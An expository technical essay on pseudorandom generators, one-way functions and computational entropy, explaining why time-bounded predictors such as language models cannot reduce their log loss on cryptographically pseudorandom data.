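# Pseudorandomness and cryptographic hardness as limits on what a bounded predictor can learn

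## Prediction, code length and limited computation

A string of bits is pseudorandom if a short, fast program produced it but no observer with a realistic amount of computing time can tell it from random coin flips. Modern cryptography depends on such strings because an encrypted message should look like noise to everyone without the key, even though a simple procedure produced it. Pseudorandomness also limits learning, because a fast learner cannot find any pattern in data that look like noise to every fast observer, even if a simple rule generated the data.

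Language models have made the question practical. A language model is a predictor that takes the text so far and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Training adjusts it to give high probability to the tokens that actually follow. A common argument holds that a model that predicts well enough must have learned to represent whatever produced the text. Part of the support for this argument comes from information theory, where prediction and data compression are nearly the same task, but the classical results there place no limit on running time.

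### Log loss and code length

A predictor $Q$ assigns a probability to each possible outcome before it sees which one occurs. If the outcome is $x$, its log loss is $\log 1/Q(x)$ bits, where the logarithm has base 2. For a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, a predictor that puts 90% on heads loses 0.15 bits on each head and 3.32 bits on each tail, an average of about 0.47 bits per toss. A predictor that always puts 50% on heads loses exactly 1 bit per toss. An overconfident predictor that puts 99% on heads also does worse than the first, with an average loss of 0.68 bits.

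These numbers are also message lengths. Suppose someone wants to send the results in zeros and ones, using codewords of which none is the beginning of another, so that the receiver can always tell where a codeword ends. Under that rule short codewords are scarce. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, set out the exact constraint, which L. G. Kraft discovered: a code with codeword lengths $l_1, l_2, \ldots$ exists if and only if

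$$\sum_i 2^{-l_i} \le 1.$$

A codeword of length $l$ therefore uses $2^{-l}$ of a total budget of 1, so these shares can be treated as probabilities. Conversely, any probability distribution $Q$ gives a code in which outcome $x$ has a codeword of about $\log 1/Q(x)$ bits.

The "roughly" is needed because a codeword must have a whole number of bits. Coding each toss separately takes one bit per toss, since no codeword can be shorter than that. Coding tosses in groups lowers the average. For pairs, let 0 stand for two heads (probability 0.81), 10 for heads then tails, 110 for tails then heads and 111 for two tails. This code averages 1.29 bits per pair, or 0.65 bits per toss. The best code for groups of three averages 0.53 bits per toss.

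Arithmetic coding extends this to the entire sequence, which it treats as a single outcome. It assigns each possible sequence its own interval between 0 and 1, as wide as the sequence's probability under $Q$, and transmits just enough binary digits of the midpoint to identify the interval. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) gives an upper bound of $\log 1/Q(x) + 2$ bits on the length of the codeword for $x$. The 2 extra bits are added only once for the whole sequence, so a thousand tosses of the coin take at most about 471 bits on average.

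A language model's probability for a whole text is the product of its next-token probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, so the losses on individual tokens add up to the length of the compressed text. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang et al., 2023) therefore describes the standard way of training language models as "a maximum-compression objective".

### Why the true distribution is the best predictor

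Let $P$ be the distribution that the data really come from. The expected log loss of a predictor $Q$ then splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\left[\log \frac{1}{Q(x)}\right] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\left[\log \frac{1}{P(x)}\right]}_{H(P)} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\left[\log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\right]}_{KL(P\,\|\,Q)}$$

The proof is to average $\log 1/Q(x) = \log 1/P(x) + \log P(x)/Q(x)$ over $x$ drawn from $P$. The first term averages to $H(P)$, the Shannon entropy of the source, which does not depend on the predictor. The second averages to $KL(P\,\|\,Q)$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between source and predictor, which is never negative and is zero only when $Q$ and $P$ agree. For the 90% coin, the entropy is 0.47 bits per toss, and the divergence is 0.53 bits per toss for the 50% predictor and 0.21 for the 99% predictor.

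So the entropy is the lowest expected loss any model can reach, and the true distribution reaches it. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) states the usual conclusion that "the true data-generating process is a perfect model of itself". Since the entropy is constant, training a model to lower its loss is the same as training it to lower its divergence from the source.

The loss depends only on the probabilities $Q$ assigns, so the method and time used to compute them do not affect it.

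### Entropy, program length and running time

In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon (1948) defined the entropy of a list of probabilities $p_1, \ldots, p_n$ as $-\sum p_i \log p_i$, which for a coin is $-(p \log p + q \log q)$. He also proved that nearly all long sequences from a source have about the same probability, which the entropy determines. A thousand tosses of the 90% coin therefore behave almost as if there were only $2^{469}$ possible sequences, all equally likely, instead of $2^{1000}$.

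Entropy measures the randomness of a source, while Kolmogorov complexity measures the randomness of a single string. The complexity $K(x)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints $x$ and then halts. The first $n$ binary digits of $\pi$ look patternless, but a fixed program can print them given $n$, so their complexity is only about $\log n$ bits. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) shows by counting programs that fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than 10 bits shorter than the string. The choice of programming language shifts $K$ by at most a constant, and no algorithm can compute $K$ for every string. For typical long outputs of a simple random source, $K$ per symbol is close to the source's entropy, which is about 0.47 bits a toss for the 90% coin.

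Both measures ignore running time completely. A program that needs $2^{1000}$ steps counts as a valid description of its output, on equal terms with one that finishes at once. Time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity, $K^t(x)$, repairs this in part: it is the length of the shortest program that prints $x$ within $t(n)$ steps, where $n$ is the length of $x$. (The complexity theorist Leonid Levin proposed a variant, which the survey *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (2022) also covers, with no fixed limit: a slower program simply scores as a longer one.)

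The repair is only partial because the time limit applies to the program that prints the string, not to the search for that program. Suppose a fast program expands a secret 128-bit seed into a million bits. The output has a small $K^t$, since the seed and the code together are a short, fast description of it. *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Liu and Pass, 2020) makes this point about every pseudorandom string. Somebody who sees only the million bits may have no feasible way to find that description.

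### Efficient algorithms and negligible advantages

Theorists usually call an algorithm efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps is at most some polynomial in the input length $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. For $n = 100$, an algorithm with $n^3$ steps takes a million, while one that tries every string of 100 bits takes about $10^{30}$. In many of the theorems, the efficient algorithm also receives an "advice" string of polynomial length for each input length, which it doesn't have to compute. Proving that the algorithm must fail even with this help is a stronger result.

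Polynomial time is a crude definition of efficiency. An algorithm that takes $n^{100}$ steps counts as efficient, although nobody could run it, and a trained network can do only a fixed amount of computation per token, much less than a polynomial bound allows. Finzi and colleagues suspect that finer distinctions, such as between quadratic time and higher powers, also matter in machine learning. Polynomial time is convenient, though, because an efficient algorithm that calls another efficient algorithm as a subroutine is still efficient, so the definition does not depend on how anybody divides up the work.

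A similar convention determines when a predictor counts as successful. If it guesses a fair-looking bit correctly with probability $1/2 + \varepsilon$, its advantage is $\varepsilon$. The advantage is negligible if, as $n$ grows, it eventually falls below $1/p(n)$ for every polynomial $p$. For example, $2^{-n}$ is negligible, but $1/n^{10}$ is not. The threshold is set this way because an efficient algorithm can repeat an attempt polynomially many times, which may turn an advantage of $1/n^{10}$ into a substantial one but leaves an advantage of $2^{-n}$ negligible. Small advantages look even smaller when measured in log loss. A predictor that is right 51% of the time saves about 0.0003 bits per bit of data.

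### Learning from examples

The time spent finding a predictor counts as well as the time spent running it. Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, asked which concepts a machine can learn from examples in a "reasonable (polynomial) number of steps". The resulting framework is called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning.

Servedio (2025) gives the modern definition in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*. A hidden rule $f$ from a known class labels every object 0 or 1. The learner receives labeled objects drawn independently from an unknown distribution and outputs a hypothesis $h$. Given an error parameter $\varepsilon$ and a confidence parameter $\delta$, with probability at least $1-\delta$ the hypothesis must disagree with $f$ on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of new objects from the same distribution. This guarantee must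 hold for every rule in the class and every distribution. Learning is efficient if the number of examples and the running time are polynomial in $n$, $1/\varepsilon$ and $1/\delta$, and the hypothesis is quick to evaluate. Without the condition on evaluation, a learner could output its sample with an instruction to search through all possible rules later.

Conjunctions, which are rules such as "feature 1 is present and feature 3 is absent", are a simple example. The learner starts with a list of every possible condition and removes those that each positive example violates. With four features, the positive example 1100 removes "1 is absent", "2 is absent", "3 is present" and "4 is present". The conjunction of the remaining conditions fits the whole sample.

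Why should a rule that fits the sample also predict well? A rule with error above $\varepsilon$ survives $m$ random examples with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m$. Adding this up over all the hypotheses in a finite class $\mathcal{H}$ shows that

$$m = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln |\mathcal{H}| + \ln \frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

examples are enough. With 20 features there are $3^{20}$ conjunctions, about 3.5 billion, and 532 examples suffice to find one with at most 5% error at 99% confidence.

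The bound contains only the logarithm of the number of hypotheses, so it grows with the length of a rule's description. Servedio points out that a polynomial number of examples is therefore enough even for the class of all Boolean circuits of polynomial size, which covers practically any rule that a computer can apply quickly. But the learner must still find a rule that fits the examples, and he writes that "consistent hypotheses are powerful, but they may be hard to come by". For conjunctions, the learner can quickly find a consistent rule by striking out conditions, whereas for circuits the method that always works is to try them all.

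The PAC definition also doesn't restrict the form of the hypothesis. In one of Servedio's cases, the rule to be learned is an OR of at most $k$ conjunctions. When $k$ is a constant, the efficient algorithm for these rules returns an AND of many short ORs. This hypothesis predicts as well as the definition requires, but it may look nothing like the formula that produced the labels.

### Good prediction and the process behind the data

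With unlimited time, a predictor can always reach the entropy of its source. How much a time limit matters depends on the source, and for some sources it can keep the predictor far from the entropy. One such source uses a pseudorandom generator $G$, an efficient program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that no efficient test can distinguish from coin flips. The source picks a random 128-bit seed $s$, prints the million bits of $G(s)$, and then prints $s$.

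The entropy of this source is 128 bits, because the seed determines everything else. The file is easy to compress by keeping only the last 128 bits, which are the seed, and running $G$ on them to recover the rest. A predictor that reads from left to right could, given unlimited time, try all $2^{128}$ seeds, drop those that contradict the bits so far, and finish with a total loss of 128 bits. A fast predictor can do essentially no better than 50% on each of the million bits, so its total loss is about a million bits.

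Mazor and colleagues prove a general version of this. If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert), then some sources have an efficient code that reaches their entropy exactly, while every efficient next-token model has an excess loss that grows at least in proportion to the length of the output. Under a time limit, a good predictor still yields a good code, but the converse can fail. Prediction and coding remain equivalent, to within 2 bits, for codes that preserve alphabetical order. A next-token model needs the total probability of all strings that share a given beginning. Those strings form a single block in alphabetical order, so with such a code an algorithm can find both ends of the block by binary search.

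In the example with the seed, the best fast model of the first million bits is a fair coin, which contains no part of $G$. This model predicts badly, so it doesn't contradict the claim that good prediction requires a copy of the process. But it shows that the standard for "good" prediction has to be specified, because the lowest loss a fast model can achieve may be far above the entropy. Finzi and colleagues add that a model with limited computing time may even have to learn structure that the generating program never used.

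If a model predicts its data well, must it contain the process that generated the data? When the model has limited time, that process may be impossible to find or too slow to run. What does a model contain if it predicts as well as its time allows?

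## Pseudorandom generators

In the example with the 128-bit seed, the best fast model of the million bits was a fair coin. This depends on the generator, because many programs print random-looking numbers that are easy to predict.

The linear congruential generator is a common program of this kind. It stores a number $s$ below a prime $p$. At each step it replaces $s$ with the remainder of $as+b$ on division by $p$ and outputs the last binary digit of the new $s$. Håstad, Impagliazzo and colleagues (1999) note in *A Pseudorandom Generator from Any One-Way Function* that the output passes a variety of standard statistical tests. But according to Stanford's *Pseudo-Random Number Generators*, about $\log p$ output bits are enough to recover the seed efficiently, and after that every bit is predictable.

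### Passing every efficient test

Cryptographers therefore require the output to pass every efficient test, including tests that nobody has thought of yet. A test is an algorithm $D$ that reads a string and outputs 1 or 0. Goldreich (2008), in *Pseudorandom Generators*, defines a pseudorandom generator as a deterministic polynomial-time algorithm $G$ that stretches a seed of $k$ bits into $\ell(k) > k$ bits, such that for every probabilistic polynomial-time test $D$, every positive polynomial $p$ and all sufficiently large $k$,

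$$\Big|\Pr[D(G(U_k)) = 1] - \Pr[D(U_{\ell(k)}) = 1]\Big| < \frac{1}{p(k)},$$

where $U_k$ is a uniformly random string of $k$ bits. In words, $D$ outputs 1 almost equally often on generator output and on coin flips.

The definition fixes the generator before the test, so a test may run for much longer than the generator does. It may not run for exponential time, because it could then try all $2^k$ seeds and output 1 if any of them reproduces the string. Such a test always outputs 1 on generator output. With a 128-bit seed and a million output bits, it outputs 1 on coin flips with probability at most $2^{-999{,}872}$.

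### From one-way functions to generators

The usual raw material for a generator is a one-way function. A function $f$ is one-way if a polynomial-time algorithm computes it and, for every probabilistic polynomial-time algorithm $A$, every positive polynomial $p$ and all sufficiently large $n$,

$$\Pr_{x}\big[A(f(x)) \in f^{-1}(f(x))\big] < \frac{1}{p(n)},$$

where $x$ is a random string of $n$ bits. The algorithm $A$ succeeds if it finds any input that $f$ maps to the given output, not necessarily the original one. The probability runs over random inputs, so $f$ must be hard to invert typically and not just in a few bad cases. One candidate is multiplication of two large random primes, which is easy to do and seems hard to undo. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist.

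Any pseudorandom generator yields a one-way function. If $G$ stretches a $k$-bit seed to $2k$ bits, let $f(x,y) = G(x)$. A fast inverter for $f$ would give a test that distinguishes outputs of $G$ from random strings. The test runs the inverter on a string and checks whether the seed it returns reproduces that string. A random $2k$-bit string passes with probability at most $2^{-k}$, since that bounds the probability that it has a seed.

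Building a generator from a one-way function takes more work, because a one-way function may still reveal a lot about its input. If $f$ is one-way, so is the function that maps $(x, r)$ to $(f(x), r)$, which outputs half of its input unchanged. A generator needs a hard-core bit $b(x)$, which is easy to compute from $x$ but which no efficient algorithm can guess from $f(x)$ with more than a negligible advantage over chance. Goldreich and Levin, in *A Hard-Core Predicate for all One-Way Functions*, found one that works for every one-way function. Their $b(x)$ records whether $x$ has an odd number of ones at a randomly chosen, public set of positions.

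Manuel Blum and Silvio Micali had already shown how to turn a hard-core bit into a generator. The construction needs a one-way function that is also a permutation, meaning that it only reorders its possible inputs. Start with a random $x$, output $b(x)$, replace $x$ with $f(x)$, and repeat. A toy version uses $f(x) = 2^x \bmod 19$, which permutes the numbers from 1 to 18. With the starting number 5 and the positions 2, 3 and 5 of a five-digit binary number, the first six steps are:

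| $x$ | In binary | Digits 2, 3 and 5 | Output bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 00101 | 0, 1, 1 | 0 |
| 13 | 01101 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 00011 | 0, 0, 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 01000 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 01001 | 1, 0, 1 | 0 |
| 18 | 10010 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

Anybody can invert this $f$ by trying 18 exponents. A serious version needs a prime with hundreds of digits.

The security argument reads the output backwards. Suppose a fast algorithm could predict each bit from the bits that come after it. Somebody who has $f(x)$ but not $x$ can compute $f(f(x))$ and so on, and therefore every output bit after $b(x)$. Giving those bits to the algorithm would produce a good guess of $b(x)$, which is impossible for a hard-core bit. (The argument needs a permutation because then $x$ is uniformly random at every step, just as it was at the start.)

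So no efficient algorithm can predict the reversed output bit by bit. The definition of a generator requires more, because a test may use the whole string at once.

### Yao's equivalence and the hybrid argument

Andrew Yao showed in 1982 that a distribution on strings passes every efficient test if and only if no efficient algorithm can predict the next bit from the earlier ones with more than a negligible advantage over random guessing.

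It is easy to turn a predictor for some bit of the generator's output into a test that distinguishes the output from coin flips. The test runs the predictor on the bits before that one and outputs 1 if the prediction is right. The prediction is right half the time on coin flips and more often on the generator's output.

For the other direction, suppose a test $D$ outputs 1 with probability $\varepsilon$ higher on the generator's $n$-bit output than on coin flips. (If the difference is negative, swap the test's answers.) Let $H_i$ be a mixed string, or hybrid, that has its first $i$ bits from the generator and the rest from coin flips. Then $H_0$ is all coin flips and $H_n$ is real output. Write $p_i$ for the probability that $D$ outputs 1 on $H_i$. The total difference is the sum of $n$ small steps:

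$$\varepsilon = p_n - p_0 = \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} (p_{i+1} - p_i).$$

At least one step must therefore be $\varepsilon/n$ or larger. The hybrids on either side of that step differ only in whether bit $i+1$ is real, so $D$ must be sensitive to that bit.

This gives a predictor for bit $i+1$. It reads the first $i$ real bits, flips a coin $c$ as a provisional guess for the next one, fills up the string with further coin flips and runs $D$. If $D$ outputs 1, the prediction is $c$, and otherwise it is the opposite bit. To see how often this is right, note that when $c$ happens to be correct the string is distributed like $H_{i+1}$, so $D$ outputs 1 with probability $p_{i+1}$. Let $q$ be the corresponding probability when $c$ is wrong. Since $c$ is correct half the time, $p_i = (p_{i+1} + q)/2$. The predictor succeeds with probability

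$$\tfrac12\, p_{i+1} + \tfrac12 (1 - q) = \tfrac12 + (p_{i+1} - p_i) \ge \tfrac12 + \frac{\varepsilon}{n}.$$

Turning a test into a predictor can reduce the advantage by a factor of $n$, the number of bits, which is a large loss in practice. A test with a 10% advantage on a million bits guarantees only a predictor that is right 50.00001% of the time. But $n$ is polynomial, so if every predictor's advantage is negligible, every test's advantage is too.

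The equivalence completes the Blum–Micali proof and also shows that the direction of prediction doesn't matter. A test can reverse a string before reading it, so if the reversed output is pseudorandom, the original is too, and therefore can't be efficiently predicted forwards either.

A generator that adds a single bit to its seed is enough to build one with any polynomial output length. Goldreich applies a generator from $k$ bits to $k+1$ repeatedly, each time outputting the last bit and using the other $k$ as the next seed. Replacing the steps one at a time with true randomness gives a sequence of hybrid distributions, from the construction's output to uniformly random bits. An efficient test that could tell the first from the last could be used to break the original generator.

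### Generators without permutations

Many candidate one-way functions are not permutations. If many inputs share an output, $f(x)$ may be far from uniform, and $b(x)$ may be unpredictable simply because $f(x)$ does not determine it. Håstad and colleagues showed how to build a generator from any one-way function at all. Haitner, Reingold and Vadhan (2013), in *Efficiency Improvements in Constructing Pseudorandom Generators from One-Way Functions*, divide their construction into four steps:

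1. Choose a random $x$, a random hash function $h$ (a function that scrambles its input) and a random length $i$. Output $f(x)$, $h$ and the first $i$ bits of $h(x)$. If $2^r$ inputs share the output $f(x)$, about $r$ bits of $h(x)$ are enough to single out $x$ among them. The next few bits then contain no real randomness, but they look random to a fast observer, who would have to invert $f$ to predict them. When $i$ falls in the right place, the output appears to have more entropy than it really has.
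2. Do this with many independent inputs, so that the small surplus of apparent entropy adds up and varies less.
3. Hash the combined output down to a shorter string that looks uniform, and hash the inputs as well to extract the randomness still left in them.
4. The correct hash lengths depend on the entropy of the first output, which may be infeasible to compute. So build one generator for every possible value and combine their outputs with exclusive-or, which is pseudorandom as long as one of the guesses is right.

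The construction's seed length grows as $n^{10}$, which for $n = 100$ is $10^{20}$ bits before any constant factors. Haitner and colleagues reduced the exponent to about 4. *Counting Unpredictable Bits* (Mazor and Pass, 2023) gave a simpler proof whose generator evaluates $f$ slightly more than $n^3/\log^2 n$ times. *Constructing a Pseudorandom Generator Requires an Almost Linear Number of Calls* (Holenstein and Sinha, 2012) proved that any construction that treats $f$ as a black box needs at least on the order of $n/\log n$ evaluations. The original theorem is valuable because it establishes that pseudorandom generators exist exactly when one-way functions do.

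We can build pseudorandom functions from pseudorandom generators. A pseudorandom function $f_s$ has a short random key $s$, and anyone with the key can efficiently compute $f_s(x)$ for any input $x$. An efficient observer without the key can ask for the function's values at any inputs, but can't tell them from those of a function whose values are all independent random strings.

Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Micali built a pseudorandom function from a generator $G$ that doubles the length of its seed. The function applies $G$ to the key and splits the result in half. It keeps the left half if the first bit of the input $x$ is 0 and the right half if it is 1. It then applies $G$ to that half, uses the second bit of $x$ to choose again, and so on. For the input 101, it keeps the right half, then the left, then the right. With 128-bit keys and inputs, 128 calls to $G$ compute any one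 of $2^{128}$ values, which are too many to write out in a table. *Lower Bounds on Black-Box Constructions of Pseudorandom Functions* (2026) describes a later variant that needs only slightly more than $\log n$ calls for an $n$-bit key.

The proof is another hybrid argument. It replaces the tree's contents with true randomness one level at a time, which takes only 128 steps. An efficient observer can reach only polynomially many nodes at each level, so distinguishing two neighboring hybrids would require distinguishing that many generator outputs from truly random strings.

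### The log loss of every fast predictor

A model's log loss can serve as a test for randomness. Let $Q$ be a fast model that assigns a probability to every string of $n$ bits, and call $n - \log 1/Q(x)$ its saving on $x$ compared with a fair coin. Since the probabilities sum to 1, at most $2^{n-t}$ strings can have probability $2^{-(n-t)}$ or more, so the saving on $n$ fair coin flips is at least $t$ bits with probability at most $2^{-t}$.

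Now run $Q$ on generator output. If savings of $t$ bits were noticeably more common there, then "did $Q$ save at least $t$ bits?" would be an efficient test that the generator fails. So the probability is at most $2^{-t} + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ bounds the advantage of such tests. The expected saving is at most the sum of the probabilities of saving at least 0, 1, 2 and so on up to $n-1$ bits:

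$$\mathbb{E}[\text{saving}] \le 1 + \sum_{t=1}^{n-1}\left(2^{-t} + \varepsilon\right) < 2 + n\varepsilon.$$

Every efficient predictor therefore has an expected loss above $n - 2 - n\varepsilon$ bits, which is the bound Finzi and colleagues state. A model that gives each bit probability 1/2 has a loss of exactly $n$ bits, so it is within about 2 bits of the best efficient predictor. Finzi and colleagues also show that the program that minimizes the sum of length and loss has nearly constant length. In their terms, generator output has almost no epiplexity.

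For a million bits the bound is very strict. A predictor that put 51% probability on the correct bit 51% of the time would save about 289 bits in total, give or take 30. Coin flips give a saving of 100 bits or more with probability at most $2^{-100}$, so a threshold of 100 bits would distinguish the generator's output from coin flips almost perfectly, which would break the generator.

The 128-bit example now has three very different sizes, depending on the measure. The last row assumes that $\varepsilon$ is at most $2^{-40}$, which makes $n\varepsilon$ about a millionth of a bit:

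| Measure of the million bits | Size in bits |
|---|---|
| Shannon entropy | at most 128 |
| Shortest fast program that prints them | at most 128 plus the length of the code for $G$ |
| Expected loss of the best fast predictor | more than 999,997 |

The entropy is exactly 128 bits if different seeds always give different outputs. The code for $G$ has a fixed length, so it doesn't matter much for long outputs. The assumption about $\varepsilon$ concerns a particular generator, because the asymptotic definition guarantees nothing about any single seed length.

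The last row also applies to file compressors. By Kraft's inequality, at most $2^{n-t}$ strings can have codewords of $n-t$ bits or fewer, so the same proof works with codeword length in place of log loss. The proof only requires the compressor to be fast.

### Weights trained on generator output

These bounds cover any fixed fast model, but training a neural network uses data to search through many possible models. Could that search find structure that no test designed in advance would detect?

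No efficient test can tell weights trained on generator output from weights trained on coin flips, because training is itself an efficient computation. Let $A$ be a training procedure that takes a data file and returns weights, with the random initialization and the shuffling of the data as part of $A$. If an efficient test $T$ could tell the two kinds of weights apart, then running $A$ and then $T$ would efficiently distinguish generator output from coin flips, which the definition of a pseudorandom generator rules out. Goldreich proves the general principle that an efficient randomized process behaves the same, as far as any efficient observer can tell, when pseudorandom bits replace its random ones. The result also holds for a training set with many outputs from independent seeds, by a hybrid argument that swaps one output at a time.

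The test $T$ can be anything a researcher could feasibly compute from the weights, such as the norm of a layer, the accuracy of a probe or the number of recognizable circuits. On average, none of these measurements differs noticeably between the two cases. The same is true of loss on new data. If a network trains on the first half of a generator's output and then predicts the second half, the experiment is an efficient test of the full string, so the network does not do noticeably better than it would on coin flips.

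A large network may memorize its training file in its weights, and it would memorize a file of coin flips equally well. If the file came from a pseudorandom generator, there may be only one seed that fits the memorized copy, but no efficient method can extract that seed.

Large training runs are far too small to break a generator with a 128-bit seed by brute force. Even if a run of $10^{27}$ operations could check one seed per operation, it would cover only about three trillionths of the $2^{128}$ possible seeds. A cleverer attack might still break a particular generator, which would show that the generator was not pseudorandom.

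### The algorithm and the seed

The generator's algorithm can be public. The definition allows every efficient test, including tests that contain the code for $G$. For example, JAX, a machine learning library, uses a public algorithm and a separate seed. As Finzi and colleagues describe, it produces random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the seed as the key. Anyone who reads the code still needs the seed to recompute the numbers directly.

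The randomness has to come from the seed. Suppose a programmer seeds a good generator $G$ with the current second of the day. There are only 86,400 possible seeds, and a predictor that contains $G$ can run it on all of them, give them equal weight and drop each one as soon as its output disagrees with the data. Its total loss on a million bits is about 16.4 bits, while a predictor without $G$ may still have a loss close to a million bits. With a random 128-bit seed, there are too many possibilities to run, and containing $G$ no longer gives the first predictor an advantage.

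The result about weights also depends on the seed, since it holds only for observers who don't have it. An evaluator with the seed can regenerate the training file and check whether the network assigns it an unusually high probability. The evaluator can then distinguish a network that memorized the file from one trained on coin flips.

If the file begins with the seed, a fast predictor that contains $G$ loses 128 bits on the seed and nothing afterwards. Near-zero loss after the seed then shows that a model computes the same outputs as $G$ on typical seeds. If the seed comes at the end or is absent, the loss on the million bits does not show whether a fast model contains $G$.

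## Measuring how random data look to a bounded observer

Generator output looks completely random to a fast observer, but most data look only partly random. A server log, for example, may mix predictable text with encrypted passwords. Computational entropy is the number of bits of randomness that data appear to contain. It can be anywhere between the true entropy and the full length. Cryptographers define it in several ways, and for some sources the definitions give very different numbers. Only one definition matches the lowest log loss that a fast next-token model can reach.

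### Tests and compressors

The definitions compare the data with a source of real randomness, usually measured by min-entropy. A source whose most likely outcome has probability $p$ has min-entropy $\log(1/p)$. Shannon entropy is an average, so it can be high even when a single guess often succeeds. Karanko's *Different Flavours of HILL Pseudoentropy and Yao Incompressibility Entropy* gives the example of a source that outputs all zeros half the time and otherwise outputs a 1 followed by random bits. For 1,000-bit strings, this source has about 500 bits of Shannon entropy but only 1 bit of min-entropy.

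Let $X$ be the data, let $T$ stand for any test up to some size limit, and let $Y$ stand for any source with min-entropy at least $k$. HILL entropy has its name from the initials of Håstad, Impagliazzo, Levin and Luby. The data have HILL entropy at least $k$ if

$$\exists Y\ \forall T:\quad \big|\Pr[T(X)=1]-\Pr[T(Y)=1]\big| \le \varepsilon.$$

A single source $Y$ has to fool all the tests. Metric entropy reverses the quantifiers, so that each test may have its own $Y$:

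$$\forall T\ \exists Y:\quad \big|\Pr[T(X)=1]-\Pr[T(Y)=1]\big| \le \varepsilon.$$

Yao entropy is about compression. It is at least $k$ if every efficient compressor $c$ and decompressor $d$ satisfy

$$\Pr[d(c(X)) = X] \le 2^{\ell-k} + \varepsilon,$$

where $\ell < k$ is the length of the compressor's output. A source with $k$ bits of real min-entropy obeys this bound, because $d$ can output at most $2^\ell$ different strings and each has probability at most $2^{-k}$. With $k = 100$, compression to 90 bits may succeed about once in a thousand attempts. In the asymptotic versions, the size limit can be any polynomial and $\varepsilon$ is negligible.

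Metric entropy can be described more simply by counting the strings a test accepts. If a test accepts $A$ strings, it accepts a sample from a source with min-entropy $k$ with probability at most $A/2^k$. If a fast test accepts samples from $X$ noticeably more often than that, this one test distinguishes $X$ from every such source, so the metric entropy of $X$ is below $k$.

A compressor and decompressor provide a test of this kind. The test runs both and accepts if the original string comes back, which can happen for at most $2^\ell$ strings. Data that compress below $k$ bits therefore have metric entropy below $k$. The converse is doubtful, because a compressor must not only recognize the members of a small set but also give each one a short number from which the decompressor can recover it.

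### How the definitions compare

Apart from small losses in the size limit and in $\varepsilon$, HILL entropy is at most metric entropy, which is at most Yao entropy. Wee's *On Pseudoentropy versus Compressibility* (2004) summarizes what Boaz Barak, Ronen Shaltiel and Avi Wigderson proved about the reverse directions, including that HILL and metric entropy are equivalent for circuits. The proof treats the definition as a game in which one player picks $Y$ and the other picks a test. If every $Y$ loses to some test, von Neumann's minimax theorem gives a single random mixture of tests that beats every $Y$, and a somewhat larger circuit can approximate the mixture by running many tests and combining their answers. Barak, Shaltiel and Wigderson also found that HILL and metric entropy differ in a weaker model of computation, where programs read each input bit once, in a fixed order, with a small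 fixed memory.

All three entropies agree for circuits with an NP oracle, a subroutine that can find a solution whenever a fast program can check solutions. With this oracle, circuits that can recognize the members of a set can also compress them. The compressor stores a short hash of the string, and the decompressor uses the oracle to find the member of the set with that hash.

Without the oracle, the decompressor can only try candidates. If the hash is 20 bits shorter than the string, about a million strings share it, and the decompressor has to run the recognition test on each. Every further bit of compression doubles the work, so this method saves only about $\log n$ bits in polynomial time. Wee proved that sometimes no efficient method does better. In the proof, every algorithm can query a random function $f$ that stretches short strings to $n$ bits, and can test whether a given string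 is an output of $f$. The outputs may have only $n/2$ bits of entropy, and the test keeps their HILL entropy equally low. But a decompressor that produces $f(x)$ must either look up $f$ at $x$, which would amount to inverting $f$, or guess $f(x)$ without looking it up.

### Data that a fast program can recognize but not compress

Wee's result concerns a hypothetical world with a random function built in. Hsiao, Lu and Reyzin (2007), in *Conditional Computational Entropy, or Toward Separating Pseudoentropy from Compressibility*, replaced the hypothetical parts with cryptography. Their source uses a generator $G$ that stretches $n$ bits to $\lambda$ bits, and a long random string $r$ that everyone can read. It picks a random seed and prints the generator's output $y$ with a proof $\pi$ that $y$ is an output of $G$. The proof is a non-interactive zero-knowledge proof, so anyone can check it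 quickly against $r$, but a fast observer learns nothing else useful from it, such as the seed.

The proof checker can tell these data from every high-entropy source. It always accepts the real data. There are at most $2^n$ seeds, and the proof system allows at most $2^{2n}$ proofs for each, so for nearly every $r$ the checker accepts at most $2^{3n}$ strings. It therefore accepts a sample from a source with $3n+1$ bits of min-entropy given $r$ with probability at most about one half, so the HILL entropy of the real data given $r$ is below $3n+1$.

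A fast compressor can't use this, as the simulator that comes with a zero-knowledge proof shows. The simulator is an efficient program that takes a string $y$ and makes up both a proof $\pi'$ and a public string $r'$ to go with it. When $y$ is an output of $G$, no fast observer can tell the simulated data from real data. The same holds when $y$ is $\lambda$ coin flips, because the outputs of $G$ look like coin flips to such an observer. Compressing, decompressing and comparing the result with the original is an efficient test, so a fast compressor must succeed about equally often on the real data and on data simulated from coin flips. The simulated data contain $\lambda$ coin flips that are independent of $r'$, and a compressor can fit these into $\ell$ bits and recover them with probability at most $2^{\ell-\lambda}$. The real data therefore have Yao entropy at least $\lambda$.

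Under these bounds, a 128-bit seed and a million bits of output would give less than 385 bits of HILL entropy and at least a million bits of Yao entropy. The proof assumes that it is hard to solve a standard problem about squares modulo a product of two secret primes.

The simulated data have high entropy and look real, but they do not raise the HILL entropy because the conditional definition keeps the public string $r$ as it is. A random $y$ is almost never an output of $G$, so the simulator can supply an acceptable proof only by choosing $r'$ specially. With a truly random $r$, false statements almost never have acceptable proofs, so the simulated data don't qualify as a substitute source. If $r$ counted as part of the data, this argument for low HILL entropy would fail.

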